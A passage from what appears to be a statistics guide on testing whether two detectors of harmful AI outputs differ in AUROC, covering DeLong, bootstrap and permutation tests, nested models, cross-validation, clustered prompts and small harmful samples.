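Hanley and McNeil published the main earlier method in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). It has the same null hypothesis as the DeLong test, equal AUROCs, and the same formula for the standard error of the difference. However, it takes r from a printed table, which software has since made unnecessary. The researcher calculates how strongly the two detectors' scores correlate within each class, and the table converts this into a correlation between the AUROCs. The conversion assumes that each detector's scores are normally distributed in each class, at least after rescaling. Word counts with many zeros, or judge ratings with only a few levels, fit that assumption poorly.

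The paired bootstrap also tests for equal AUROCs, but it replaces the variance formula with simulation. A program draws outputs at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the original size. It calculates both AUROCs on this new set, records the difference and repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the recorded differences serves as the standard error.

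Both detectors must use the same drawn outputs each time, because separate draws would lose the correlation. Stratifying the draws by class also helps, because every new set in the nine-output example then has four harmful and five benign outputs. Without stratification, about one set in 175 would contain only one class and have no AUROC. Robin and colleagues' software stratifies by default and draws 2,000 sets. They advise 10,000 for a result accurate to two significant digits.

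*Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers* uses 10,000 stratified draws to compare AUROCs. It reports the middle 95% of the AUROC differences as a confidence interval, along with the share of differences at or below zero. It treats comparing separate confidence intervals as only a rule of thumb, even when the intervals don't overlap.

In the nine-output example, the stratified bootstrap's standard error approaches 0.131 as the number of draws grows, which gives a p-value of 0.13, compared with 0.11 from the DeLong test. Robin and colleagues also found close agreement between the two methods. The bootstrap is slower, but it works for measures that the DeLong test cannot handle. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), for example, uses the DeLong test for AUROC and a paired bootstrap for F1 and recall.

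*A permutation test sensitive to differences in areas for comparing ROC curves* (Bandos, Rockette and Gur, 2005) describes an alternative to the DeLong test. Its null hypothesis is that the two detectors' scores for each output are interchangeable. The test swaps the scores for a random selection of outputs, recalculates the gap between the AUROCs and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of swapped datasets with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

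A word count of 12 and a probability of 0.8 are on different scales and can't be swapped directly, so the researcher first converts each detector's scores to ranks. In the nine-output example, h1, h2, b4 and b5 have the same rank with both detectors, so swapping them changes nothing. Swapping or keeping the ranks of each of the other five outputs gives 2⁵ = 32 different datasets. Only the original dataset and the one with every pair swapped have an AUROC gap of 0.20 or more in either direction. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, which is the smallest these ranks can give.

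Braun and Alonzo (2008), in *A modified sign test for comparing paired ROC curves*, also avoid the problem of different scales, by leaving the scores in place and shuffling the class labels separately for each detector.

Swapping scores tests the null hypothesis that the two sets of scores are interchangeable, which is stricter than equal AUROCs. Detectors C and D from the discussion of AUROC have equal areas, but their scores are not interchangeable because one separates the top of the ranking well and the other the bottom. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) uses this kind of test to compare scores for knee scans. Because of the stricter null hypothesis, the paper warns against treating it as a general test of equal AUROCs and adds a DeLong-type test as a check.

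*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) shows a problem with a related test, which compares one model's AUROC in two groups of people by shuffling people between the groups. If the groups have different shares of positive cases, the test is not valid for checking whether the AUROCs are equal. Dividing the AUROC gap by its standard error in every shuffled dataset solves the problem in large samples. The paired design avoids this particular problem because both detectors score the same harmful and benign outputs. Hossain and Sumi's simulations are also reassuring. When the areas were equal but the curves differed, with 80 cases per class, the test of Bandos and colleagues reported a difference 4% to 6% of the time.

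### Tests of whole curves

Two detectors with equal AUROCs may still differ at some thresholds. To check for such differences, *A distribution-free procedure for comparing receiver operating characteristic curves* (Venkatraman and Begg, 1996) tests the null hypothesis that the two ROC curves are identical everywhere.

Their method ranks the outputs by each detector's scores and compares the detectors at every cut-off, where both flag the same number of outputs. At each cut-off, it takes the difference between the number of outputs that only the simple detector classifies correctly and the number that only the complex one does. When each detector flags two outputs in the nine-output example, the simple one flags h1 and b1 and the complex one flags h1 and h3. Only the complex detector classifies h3 and b1 correctly, so the difference is 2. It is also 2 at three other cut-offs and 0 at the remaining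 four, for a total of 8. The method then randomly swaps the two detectors' ranks for individual outputs to estimate how often a total that large would arise by chance.

The method ignores the sign of each difference before adding them up. If one detector is better at low FPRs and the other at high ones, the differences therefore accumulate, whereas in a comparison of areas they cancel out. Hossain and Sumi's simulations show the effect. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which each test reported a difference, with 80 cases per class and a score correlation of 0.5:

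| True curves | DeLong | Bandos | Venkatraman and Begg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, both areas 0.80 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Not crossing, areas 0.70 and 0.80 | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Crossing, both areas 0.80 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 41% |
| Crossing, areas 0.70 and 0.80 | 60% | 61% | 81% |

When the curves do not cross, the choice of test hardly matters. When they cross and have equal areas, only the whole-curve test regularly detects the difference. The two area tests should report a difference only about 5% of the time when the areas are equal, although Hossain and Sumi count this against them. For someone choosing a detector, Hossain and Sumi also go too far in recommending the whole-curve test without reservation whenever curves cross, because a significant result shows that the curves differ somewhere but not which detector is better or at which FPRs.

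Venkatraman, in *A permutation test to compare receiver operating characteristic curves*, extended the whole-curve test to detectors tested on different outputs. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) instead fits a statistical model to both sets of scores. The model can adjust for other variables, so a researcher could compare two detectors' curves for answers of the same length.

Robin and colleagues give an example of a real difference that was irrelevant to the decision. They compared a clinical scale with a blood protein as predictors of poor recovery in 141 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. They needed few false alarms, so they compared the areas under the curves only at FPRs below 10%, and found no significant difference (p = 0.8). Venkatraman's test on the whole curves did find a significant difference (p = 0.004), but the curves differed where the TPR was above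 90%, a region they did not intend to use.

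## When is a DeLong p-value invalid?

A program for the DeLong test needs only the labels and both detectors' scores, and it returns a p-value even when the test is invalid. The p-value is valid if the developer finished both detectors before the test, the AI outputs are independent of one another, and the researcher chose the comparison before seeing the results. If any of these conditions fails, the test may miss real differences or report differences that do not exist.

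### Nested models tested on their training data

Two models are nested when one has all the other's predictors and at least one more. For example, a logistic regression on word counts is nested in one that also uses a guard model's score. Medical researchers compare nested models when they add a new blood marker to an existing risk model, and they have argued for years about whether they can use the DeLong test to judge if the marker helps.

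The argument began with contradictory results, such as those of a heart disease study cited by Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*. A marker was a significant predictor in the regression (p = 0.03), but adding it did not significantly increase the AUROC, which rose from 0.773 to 0.783.

To investigate, they simulated groups of 500 patients with one established marker and one new one. They fitted a logistic regression with and without the new marker, used both regressions to score the same 500 patients, and compared the AUROCs with the DeLong test. They also ran a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the new marker improves the regression's fit by more than chance would. The table shows how often each test found an effect when the two markers were uncorrelated and the established one was 0.3 standard deviations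 higher, on average, in patients with the disease:

| Average difference in the new marker (standard deviations) | Likelihood ratio test | DeLong test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless marker) | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 59.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 35.9% |

When the marker was useless, the DeLong test's false positive rate was at most 0.6% in every setting with 500 patients, far below the intended 5%. The test is so conservative that it also misses most of the useful markers. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) reported similar simulations in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*.

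### Why a useless feature upsets the test

Suppose a simple detector's score, x, averages 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for benign ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Its AUROC is 0.760. A developer adds a feature, w, that is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and fits a regression to 500 outputs, half of them harmful. The weight on x is about 1, and the weight on w is typically about 0.1 or −0.1. The scores x and x + 0.1w have a correlation of 0.995 within each class, so they put almost all pairs of outputs in the same order.

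*Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) identifies two faults in using the DeLong test here. First, the regression fits the sign of the new weight to the training outputs. The weight is positive if w happens to be higher in the harmful outputs and negative if it happens to be lower, so the AUROC on those training outputs tends to rise either way. The DeLong test assumes that a useless feature would lower the AUROC half the time, but in the paper's simulations this happened only about 20% of the time. Second, the test treats the outputs' scores as independent, although every score uses weights fitted to all the outputs.

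In one of their settings, with 500 patients and a useless marker, z had an average of 0.353 and a variance of 0.232. The DeLong test assumes an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Despite the higher average, the spread was so narrow that z almost never reached 1.96, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level.

More data does not solve the problem. Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017), in *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, studied regressions whose weights maximize the AUROC. They proved that, when the added features are useless, the gap in AUROC shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of outputs, whereas a standard error normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The gap also follows the distribution of a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, which cannot be negative, rather than a normal distribution. Doyle-Connolly and Michael, in *Nonparametric Estimation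 of the AUC of an Index with Estimated Parameters*, explain that the two regressions converge on the same score as the data grow, so the terms that usually make the gap normally distributed cancel out.

Seshan and colleagues designed a valid test of the AUROC gap on training data. It splits the new feature into a part that the old features predict and a remainder, shuffles the remainder among the outputs, refits both regressions and recalculates z. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of z when the remainder is useless. The test's type I error rate was between 4% and 6%, but it detected useful features no more often than an ordinary regression test did. Seshan and colleagues therefore recommend the regression test, which is simpler.

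### Fixed detectors on new data

Vickers and colleagues concluded that comparing AUROCs has "vastly inferior statistical properties" to testing the regression. Chen and colleagues replied that Vickers and colleagues had misused the DeLong test. The test is meant for models that are already trained, but the simulations trained new models each time and tested them on their own training data.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations of equally good models, mentioned earlier, the DeLong test's type I error rate was between 4.4% and 5.4% across all 18 combinations of settings. The simulations drew only test scores, so the models stayed fixed. Scores were normally distributed in each class, with a mean of 0 for negative cases and 0, 1 or 1.5 for positive ones, giving AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.86. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0 or 0.6. Test sets ranged from 50 cases of each class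 to 100 negative and 200 positive cases.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Vickers and colleagues accept that the DeLong test works for comparing two separate markers, but say that ROC curves for fitted models need independent or cross-validated data. Seshan and colleagues go further and call the test invalid for regression models even on a separate validation sample.

That claim depends on the null hypothesis. On new outputs, the score x + 0.1w has a true AUROC of 0.759, slightly below the 0.760 of x alone, because w adds only noise. A larger model that has learned a chance weight for a useless feature is therefore slightly worse than the smaller one, and z will be below zero on average. This makes the DeLong test a poor test of whether w contains any information. It is still a fair test of whether the larger model, with its current weights, ranks outputs better than the smaller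 one, which is what a developer choosing between two finished detectors needs to know.

Issa, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, made such a comparison for predicting death after hip surgery. They built simple and complex models from patient records for 2011 to 2017 and applied them without refitting to 47,276 patients from 2018 to 2020. With information available at admission, the full logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.756 and the full machine learning model had 0.772. With information from the operation and afterwards, the AUROCs were 0.829 and 0.865.

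### Adding a complex score to a simple detector

Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding a guard model's score to a word-count regression would catch more harmful outputs. The developer should fit the combined detector on training data, freeze its weights and then compare it with the simple detector on a separate test set. The DeLong test is suitable for this comparison.

If there are too few outputs for a separate test set, a likelihood ratio test on the training data can show whether the guard model's score adds any information. The regression should have few inputs, because this test is also unreliable when there are many inputs and little data. When Chen and colleagues tested a sixteenth marker with no predictive value, the type I error rate was 10.3% with 90 patients and 5.5% with 960. A developer can use other data to reduce thousands of word counts to a single score, then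 fit a regression with only that score and the guard model's score as inputs.

A significant likelihood ratio test doesn't show how large the gain is. Heller and colleagues give an example of 206 patients with growths in the pancreas, where recent weight loss was a significant predictor of high-risk growths (p = 0.006) but raised the AUROC only from 0.794 to 0.813. To estimate such gains, Heller and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the square root of the gain in AUROC, then square its endpoints. In their simulations, this interval was more accurate than the usual one, especially for small gains. They intend it for cases where the added feature does help.

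Testing on training data can also make a useless detector look excellent. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually separate 1,000 training outputs perfectly, even if the activations are random numbers, because it has more weights than outputs to fit. Its AUROC on those outputs would be 1, significantly higher under the DeLong test than a good guard model's 0.90. Reusing training data can therefore produce false positives in the test, as well as the excessive caution that Vickers and colleagues found. Doyle-Connolly and Michael likewise warn that misusing the test can lead to finding a false difference or missing a real one.

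### Cross-validation

Cross-validation lets a developer use every output for testing without testing a detector on its own training data. In 10-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the outputs into ten parts, called folds. The developer trains a detector on nine folds and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until every fold has been the test set. But any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds. Each output is also used to train nine of the ten detectors, so one unusual output can affect results throughout the dataset.

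Zeng and colleagues looked for this problem in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of 1,875 studies that compared predictive models, 54% did not clearly report a statistical test or confidence interval for the comparison. Of the 210 studies that clearly named a test and applied it to results from cross-validation folds, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes the results are independent.

To measure the consequences, they drew a sample from a real dataset, made two copies and shuffled the same share of labels in each, choosing the examples separately for each copy. They trained the same algorithm on both copies and tested it on the original labels. The two copies produce equally good models on average. The DeLong test's type I error rate of 21%, mentioned earlier, came from a single run of 10-fold cross-validation on data about forest types. With 30 runs, the rate was 77%. A paired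 t-test on the fold averages had slightly lower error rates, 13% and 72%.

Repeating cross-validation makes the error worse because each output has 30 scores from each method. If a researcher treats each score as a separate output, the sample looks 30 times larger and the standard error falls by a factor of up to √30, about 5.5. An unremarkable z of 0.5 can then become 2.7. Two equally good methods will almost never have exactly the same average on a finite dataset, so with enough repeats the test will nearly always report a difference.

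As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues propose the SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated) test. It randomly divides the data into two halves, runs cross-validation separately in each and records the average performance difference between the two methods in each half. The two halves have no outputs in common, so their results are independent, and the variation between them shows how uncertain each result is. The test repeats this with J different random splits. The overall average difference has a variance of

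σ² × [1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J],

where σ² is the variance of the result from one half and ρ is the correlation between results from different splits. With 60 splits and a ρ of 0.4, the standard error is 0.63σ. A test that ignored the correlation would use 0.09σ, which is about seven times too small. As J increases, the variance approaches ρσ², so more repeats cannot reduce the uncertainty below that level.

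SHARP kept the type I error rate close to 5% in nearly all of 420 simulated scenarios. Its main drawback is that it trains each detector on less than half of the data, which could disadvantage a complex detector that needs many examples to perform well.

A simpler option is the corrected resampled t-test. It takes the performance difference in each fold and multiplies the variance of these differences by 1/J + N₂/N₁ instead of 1/J, where J is now the total number of folds over all repeats and N₁ and N₂ are the training and test set sizes. For one run of 10-fold cross-validation, this makes the standard error 1.45 times as large. The correction assumes a fixed correlation between folds. With repeated 10-fold cross-validation, the type I error rate was still clearly above 5% in 44% of the scenarios.

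Zeng and colleagues do not claim that 97% of the studies reached false conclusions. Cross-validation still gives a reasonable estimate of performance, and a large difference may remain significant with a valid test. But the ordinary DeLong test is invalid for comparing a cross-validated probe with a finished guard model, because the probe's scores still depend on one another.

### Several outputs from one prompt

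Test sets for AI systems often contain several responses to the same prompt or to paraphrases of it. For example, a test set might contain ten responses to a request for a poison recipe. If a guard model detects that request and a word list doesn't, the guard model will probably do better on all ten responses, so they contain less information than responses to ten unrelated prompts.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the component differences in the DeLong calculation are correlated within a prompt. Suppose each prompt has ten responses, all with the same label, and this correlation is 0.3. The true variance of the AUROC gap is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the DeLong formula gives, so the standard error should be 1.9 times as large. A test meant to have a 5% type I error rate would have a rate of about 31%. A strong correlation in the scores matters less if both detectors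 make the same mistakes, because the mistakes cancel in the differences.

The biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski extended the DeLong method to such clustered data in 1997. Her formula treats the prompt, and not the output, as the independent unit. For the difference between two detectors, the calculation starts with each output's component difference minus the overall AUROC gap. It adds these deviations up within each prompt before squaring them. The harmful outputs contribute

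(1/m²) × I/(I − 1) × Σᵢ Hᵢ²

to the variance, where m is the number of harmful outputs, I is the number of prompts with at least one harmful output, and Hᵢ is the sum of the deviations for the harmful outputs of prompt i. The benign outputs make a similar contribution.

This corrects the earlier z of 5.7 from ten identical copies of the nine-output example. If each output and its copies count as one prompt, the summed deviation for each harmful prompt is 10 times the original deviation, so the squares add up to 8 instead of 0.08. The harmful contribution is therefore (1/40²) × (4/3) × 8 = 0.0067, the same as with the original nine outputs. The benign contribution is unchanged at 0.0088, so z returns to 1.61, its value without the copies.

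If some prompts have both harmful and benign responses, the formula needs another term for the covariance between the two classes within a prompt. This term can be negative, for example when a detector gives all of a prompt's responses high scores because of the prompt's topic. That improves the ranking of the harmful responses but worsens the ranking of the benign ones. The ordinary DeLong test can then overstate the uncertainty, so clustering does not always make its p-values too small.

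A bootstrap over prompts gives a similar answer with less algebra. It works like the paired bootstrap described earlier, except that it draws prompts and includes every response to each. Drawing individual responses would wrongly treat responses to the same prompt as independent, as the DeLong test does.

Both methods need a sensible definition of a cluster. Paraphrases of one request belong in the same cluster, even if the dataset lists them as separate prompts. If the test set combines 20 requests with five standard ways of evading safeguards, outputs may be related through the request or the evasion method, so grouping them by request alone is not enough. Both methods also need many clusters, so a test set with 5,000 responses to eight prompts is still small. Issa and colleagues avoided clustering by keeping only one record for each patient. A developer can similarly test one randomly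 chosen response per prompt, though this wastes data.

### Choosing the winner on the test set

Developers often train a linear probe on each layer of a language model and report the best one. If they choose the layer using the test set, the reported AUROC is too high, because the chosen probe scored best partly by luck on those outputs.

A DeLong p-value is invalid if the developer used the same test data to choose which detector to compare. Suppose 32 probes and a guard model all have a true AUROC of 0.90, each measured with a standard error of 0.015, and the correlation between any two measured AUROCs is 0.8. The best probe will have a measured AUROC of about 0.914 on average. In a DeLong test, that probe will be significantly better than the guard model about 26% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a probe chosen in advance. The same problem arises when a developer tries many prompts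 for an LLM judge, or picks the strongest of several guard models as the complex detector. Choosing on validation data avoids this.

Testing every pair of detectors causes a similar problem. Six detectors form 15 pairs. If all six are equally good, with the same standard errors and correlations, the chance that at least one pair has a p-value below 0.05 is about 37%. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so each of the 15 p-values must be below 0.0033. Holm's method misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its cut-off.

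Whether a result is significant can depend on which correction for multiple tests is used. *Association between the perivascular fat attenuation index*, a medical study of 160 patients, reports five DeLong tests. Four have p-values of 0.001 or less. The fifth compares a combined model (AUROC 0.915) to its strongest single marker (0.902) and has a p-value of 0.020. This fifth result would not be significant with the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the cut-off to 0.01, but it would be with Holm's method, because the other four pass first and the last p-value then only has to be below 0.05. The paper makes no correction, on the grounds that each test answers a separate question chosen in advance.

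That argument is reasonable when a paper reports every planned test and draws a separate conclusion from each, but not when a researcher tests every pair to find a winner. Issa and colleagues tested their models pairwise to identify the best one without correcting for multiple comparisons, though they acknowledge this and advise readers to interpret the p-values with that in mind. For a comparison of simple and complex detectors, the cleanest design is to choose one detector of each kind before looking at the test data and run one test.

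### A better detector or a better way of building one?

Even a valid DeLong test supports a conclusion only about the two detectors it compares. Suppose a developer trains five probes in the same way on five separate training sets and measures their AUROCs on one very large test set. The probes score 0.87, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93, and a guard model scores 0.90. The DeLong test could correctly show that the 0.93 probe is better than the guard model and that the 0.87 probe is worse.

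Neither result shows whether this way of training probes tends to produce a better detector than the guard model. The probes have an average AUROC of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.01 from the variation between them. The 95% confidence interval is 0.87 to 0.93, which is wider than two standard errors each way because there are only five probes. A researcher who had trained only the last probe could not have seen this variation.

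A company deciding whether to deploy a particular probe needs only the narrow conclusion about that probe. But if it retrains the probe every month, the old p-value does not apply to the new version. Chen and colleagues say that a retrained model needs a new test set.

This distinction probably also explains part of the error rates that Zeng and colleagues found. Their two copies of the data had different shuffled labels, so the particular models trained on them would usually differ slightly in true performance. Detecting such a difference is an error only if the researcher concludes that one training method is better than the other.

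A general claim, such as "probes are as good as guard models", must also hold on more than one kind of data. For two to five datasets, Zeng and colleagues suggest running a valid test on each and checking whether the results agree. For more than five, they recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the performance differences by size and compares the total ranks of the positive and negative differences. Each dataset counts as one observation, however many outputs it has. With five datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, even if the same method wins every time. With six, it is 2/64, or 0.03, but the test will still miss many real differences with fewer than ten datasets.

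## What goes wrong when there are few harmful examples?

Harmful outputs are often rare and expensive to find, so a test set may contain thousands of benign outputs and only 20 harmful ones. With so few harmful examples, the AUROC will be imprecise even if the researcher meets every condition for a valid DeLong test. The usual formulas can also understate this imprecision, especially for very good detectors.

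### The smaller class limits precision

Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, sets out a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. For an AUROC of A, measured on m harmful and n benign outputs, the squared standard error is

[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(mn).

Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful outputs both score above a random benign one. Q₂ is the probability that a random harmful output scores above two random benign ones. A researcher who has no scores yet can use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact if the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution.

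When A is 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81. With 20 harmful and 200 benign outputs, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 19 × 0.00818 + 199 × 0.04263 = 8.73. Dividing by 4,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.047. Other class sizes give:

| Harmful | Benign | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.047 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.046 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
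| 200 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

Labelling 1,800 more benign outputs reduces the standard error by about 1%, while labelling 180 more harmful ones reduces it by two thirds. With unlimited benign outputs, the researcher would know exactly where each of the 20 harmful outputs ranks among them, but a different 20 harmful outputs could rank quite differently. With only 20 harmful outputs, the standard error therefore cannot fall below √(0.0426/20), or 0.046.

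These figures depend on the assumed distributions. Blume (2009) warns in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve* that sample size calculations are very sensitive to such assumptions. If the scores are instead normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the three standard errors are 0.035, 0.034 and 0.015. The smaller class still limits precision, but the first standard error is a quarter lower than before. Cleves also found that Hanley and McNeil's formula usually overstates the standard error when scores have only four to eight levels, as a judge's ratings might.

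### Perfect separation gives an interval of zero width

Suppose a detector scores every harmful output in the test set above every benign one. Each component in the DeLong calculation is then 1, so the components do not vary and the standard error is 0. The 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 1 to 1, however few outputs there are. The bootstrap has the same problem because it draws only from outputs already in the test set, so every resample also has an AUROC of 1.

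Gautam and colleagues used a bootstrap with 1,000 draws for their comparisons of 10 safe and 10 unsafe runs. For the two model sizes with an AUROC of 1.00, a bootstrap interval can only run from 1 to 1.

Ten harmful outputs are too few to justify such certainty. A detector that scores 90% of harmful outputs above all benign ones and the other 10% below all of them has a true AUROC of 0.90. The chance that ten random harmful outputs include none of the low-scoring ones is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, and the measured AUROC is then 1. Even if the detector scored a quarter of harmful outputs below all benign ones, for a true AUROC of 0.75, it would get a perfect result on about 6% of such test sets. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, call zero-width intervals misleading because they hide the uncertainty about unobserved data.

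An AUROC just below 1 also causes problems. With 20 harmful and 200 benign outputs and an AUROC of 0.97, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.027 and an interval from 0.92 to 1.02, although no AUROC can exceed 1. If the true value is 0.97, the measured AUROC can be at most 0.03 too high, but it can be much too low, because a single harmful output that scores below all the benign ones lowers the AUROC by 0.05. A symmetric interval does not reflect this skew. The standard error also tends to shrink as the measured AUROC approaches 1, so a test set that happens to give too high an AUROC also tends to give too narrow an interval.

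### How often the intervals miss

Simulations can measure how reliable a confidence interval is. The researcher chooses score distributions with a known AUROC, draws thousands of test sets and calculates the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value. This share is the interval's coverage, and it should be about 95%.

Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, drew 10,000 test sets for each combination of three AUROCs (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9) and three total sizes (40, 100 and 200), with equal classes and normally distributed scores. One of the intervals they tested was the Mann–Whitney interval. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, proved that it is the same as the DeLong interval, although an earlier study had compared the two as if they were rivals. Kampf and colleagues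 ran similar simulations with smaller and larger test sets. Together, the two papers report these results for the DeLong interval:

| Outputs per class | True AUROC | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 90% | Kampf and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.92 | 79% | Kampf and colleagues |
| 20 | 0.90 | 89% | Kottas and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.76 | 94% | Kampf and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.92 | 94% | Kampf and colleagues |
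| 1,000 | 0.92 | 95% | Kampf and colleagues |

In the worst result, with 10 outputs per class and a true AUROC of 0.92, 21% of intervals missed the true value. Nearly half of these misses were zero-width intervals. The detector separated the classes perfectly in about 9% of test sets, which gave an interval from 1 to 1 that excluded 0.92.

The DeLong interval for an AUROC of about 0.9 is unreliable with 20 harmful outputs and nearly right with 100. Neither study tested AUROCs well above 0.92, where even 100 harmful outputs may be too few. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 may rank only one or two of the 100 badly, and the estimate of uncertainty then depends entirely on those outputs.

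Small samples did better in other studies. Cleves simulated 5,000 test sets for each of 100 settings and found that, with continuous scores and 25 or more outputs per class, the DeLong standard error was close to the true one on average. But a standard error that is right on average can still be too small in the test sets where the estimated AUROC is too high, which lowers the coverage of confidence intervals.

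André and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to the scores of 19 real models on 12 medical image classification tasks, then drew artificial test sets from them. Bootstrap intervals for AUROC needed a median of about 25 images across all classes to reach 92.5% coverage. This number may be too low for near-perfect models, because a zero-width interval at 1 counts as correct if the simulated model is perfect. Across all their measures and tasks, the number of test cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand.

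The DeLong test for a difference between two detectors is more reliable than the interval for one AUROC. In the simulations by Hossain and Sumi described earlier, its type I error rate was 5.8% with 20 cases per class. If two detectors have the same ROC curve, their estimated AUROCs are skewed in the same way, so the difference is symmetric around zero. The test is less reliable when one detector has an estimated AUROC of 1, because it treats that AUROC as known exactly and all the uncertainty comes from the other detector. If both have an estimated AUROC of 1, z is 0/0 and the test gives no result.

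The unbiased variance formula mentioned earlier would not help. It usually gives a smaller standard error, so the intervals would be narrower and would miss the true value more often.

### Intervals for small classes

The logit interval avoids limits above 1. Researchers convert the AUROC, A, to ln(A/(1 − A)), which is unbounded, and divide the standard error by A(1 − A) to put it on the same scale. They then add and subtract 1.96 of these standard errors and convert both ends back. For the AUROC of 0.97 above, the interval changes from 0.92–1.02 to 0.84–0.995. The new interval extends much further below 0.97 than above it, as it should for an AUROC this close to the maximum of 1.

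In simulations by Kottas and colleagues, the logit interval's coverage was 95% to 96% in all nine settings with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases. Coverage was only slightly too low with nine benign cases for every harmful one, even though the smallest of these test sets had just four harmful cases. However, median coverage fell to 89% when the harmful scores were less spread out than the benign ones. It was also well below 95% when they were more spread out, which is surprising because the method does not assume equal spreads.

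With enough data, the ordinary and logit intervals are nearly the same. Kottas and colleagues calculated both for a blood test on 90 patients with pancreatic cancer and 51 people without it. The AUROC was 0.86, the ordinary interval was 0.80 to 0.92, and the logit interval was 0.79 to 0.91.

The logit interval does not exist when the AUROC is 1, because the conversion would divide by zero. *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers* (2015) handles such a case, with 26 patients and 41 controls, by raising the highest control value to match the lowest patient value, and describes this change as conservative. But with the DeLong standard error, the changed data give an interval that is far too narrow, with a lower limit of 0.993. The original data do not rule out an AUROC of 0.90, because a detector that misses 10% of harmful outputs would still separate 26 harmful outputs perfectly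 from the benign ones 6% of the time.

A score-type interval handles perfect separation properly. It contains every possible true AUROC within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, where the standard error is calculated from the possible true value instead of the measured one. For 10 harmful and 10 benign outputs, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.102 if the true AUROC is 0.80. Since 1.96 × 0.102 = 0.20, a measured AUROC of 1 has an interval from 0.80 to 1. This interval relies on the exponential approximation, but it is much more believable for 20 outputs than an interval of zero width.

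The best-known score-type interval is Wilson's, which is for simple proportions such as a TPR. Robert Newcombe compared seven intervals for a proportion and recommended Wilson's. Kottas and colleagues applied it to AUROC by treating the AUROC as a proportion of all the outputs. Its coverage was close to 95% at an AUROC of 0.9 but fell to 92% at lower values.

They also proposed a simpler interval, with a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/(0.75N − 1)), where A is the AUROC and N is the total number of outputs. It needs only a published AUROC and sample size, and it worked fairly well when the classes were equal in size. With nine benign cases for every harmful one, its median coverage was only 76%, because the formula assumes that a benign output adds as much information as a harmful one. With 20 harmful and 2,000 benign outputs and an AUROC of 0.90, it gives a standard error of 0.008 when it should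 be around 0.04.

Kampf and colleagues' new interval accounts for random variation in the number of harmful outputs per sample, which occurs when sampling real traffic. It failed badly in small samples. With 10 outputs per class, its coverage was 62% at an AUROC of 0.76 and 0.4% at 0.92.

### Permutation tests

Each of these intervals covers a single AUROC, so none of them tests whether two detectors differ. A permutation test can, and it doesn't need a standard error, which helps when one detector has an AUROC of 1. Suppose a complex detector scores all 20 harmful outputs above all 2,000 benign ones, while a simple detector does so for only 16 and scores the other four in the middle of the benign outputs. The AUROCs are 1.00 and 0.90. The DeLong test gives a standard error of 0.046 for the difference, so z is 2.2 and p is 0.03.

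However, the two detectors differ on only four harmful outputs. With so many benign outputs, a researcher can treat the benign scores as fixed and randomly swap the two detectors' components for each harmful output. The gap is as large as 0.10 only if all four differences favour the same detector, which happens in 2 of 16 cases, so p is 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least six such outputs. This permutation test is valid in small samples if the two components are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, but it cannot provide strong evidence from only four disagreements.

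Pauly, Asendorf and Konietschke (2014) developed permutation tests and confidence intervals for AUROC based on studentized statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. Such a statistic needs special handling when the standard error is zero.

### The case against normal approximations

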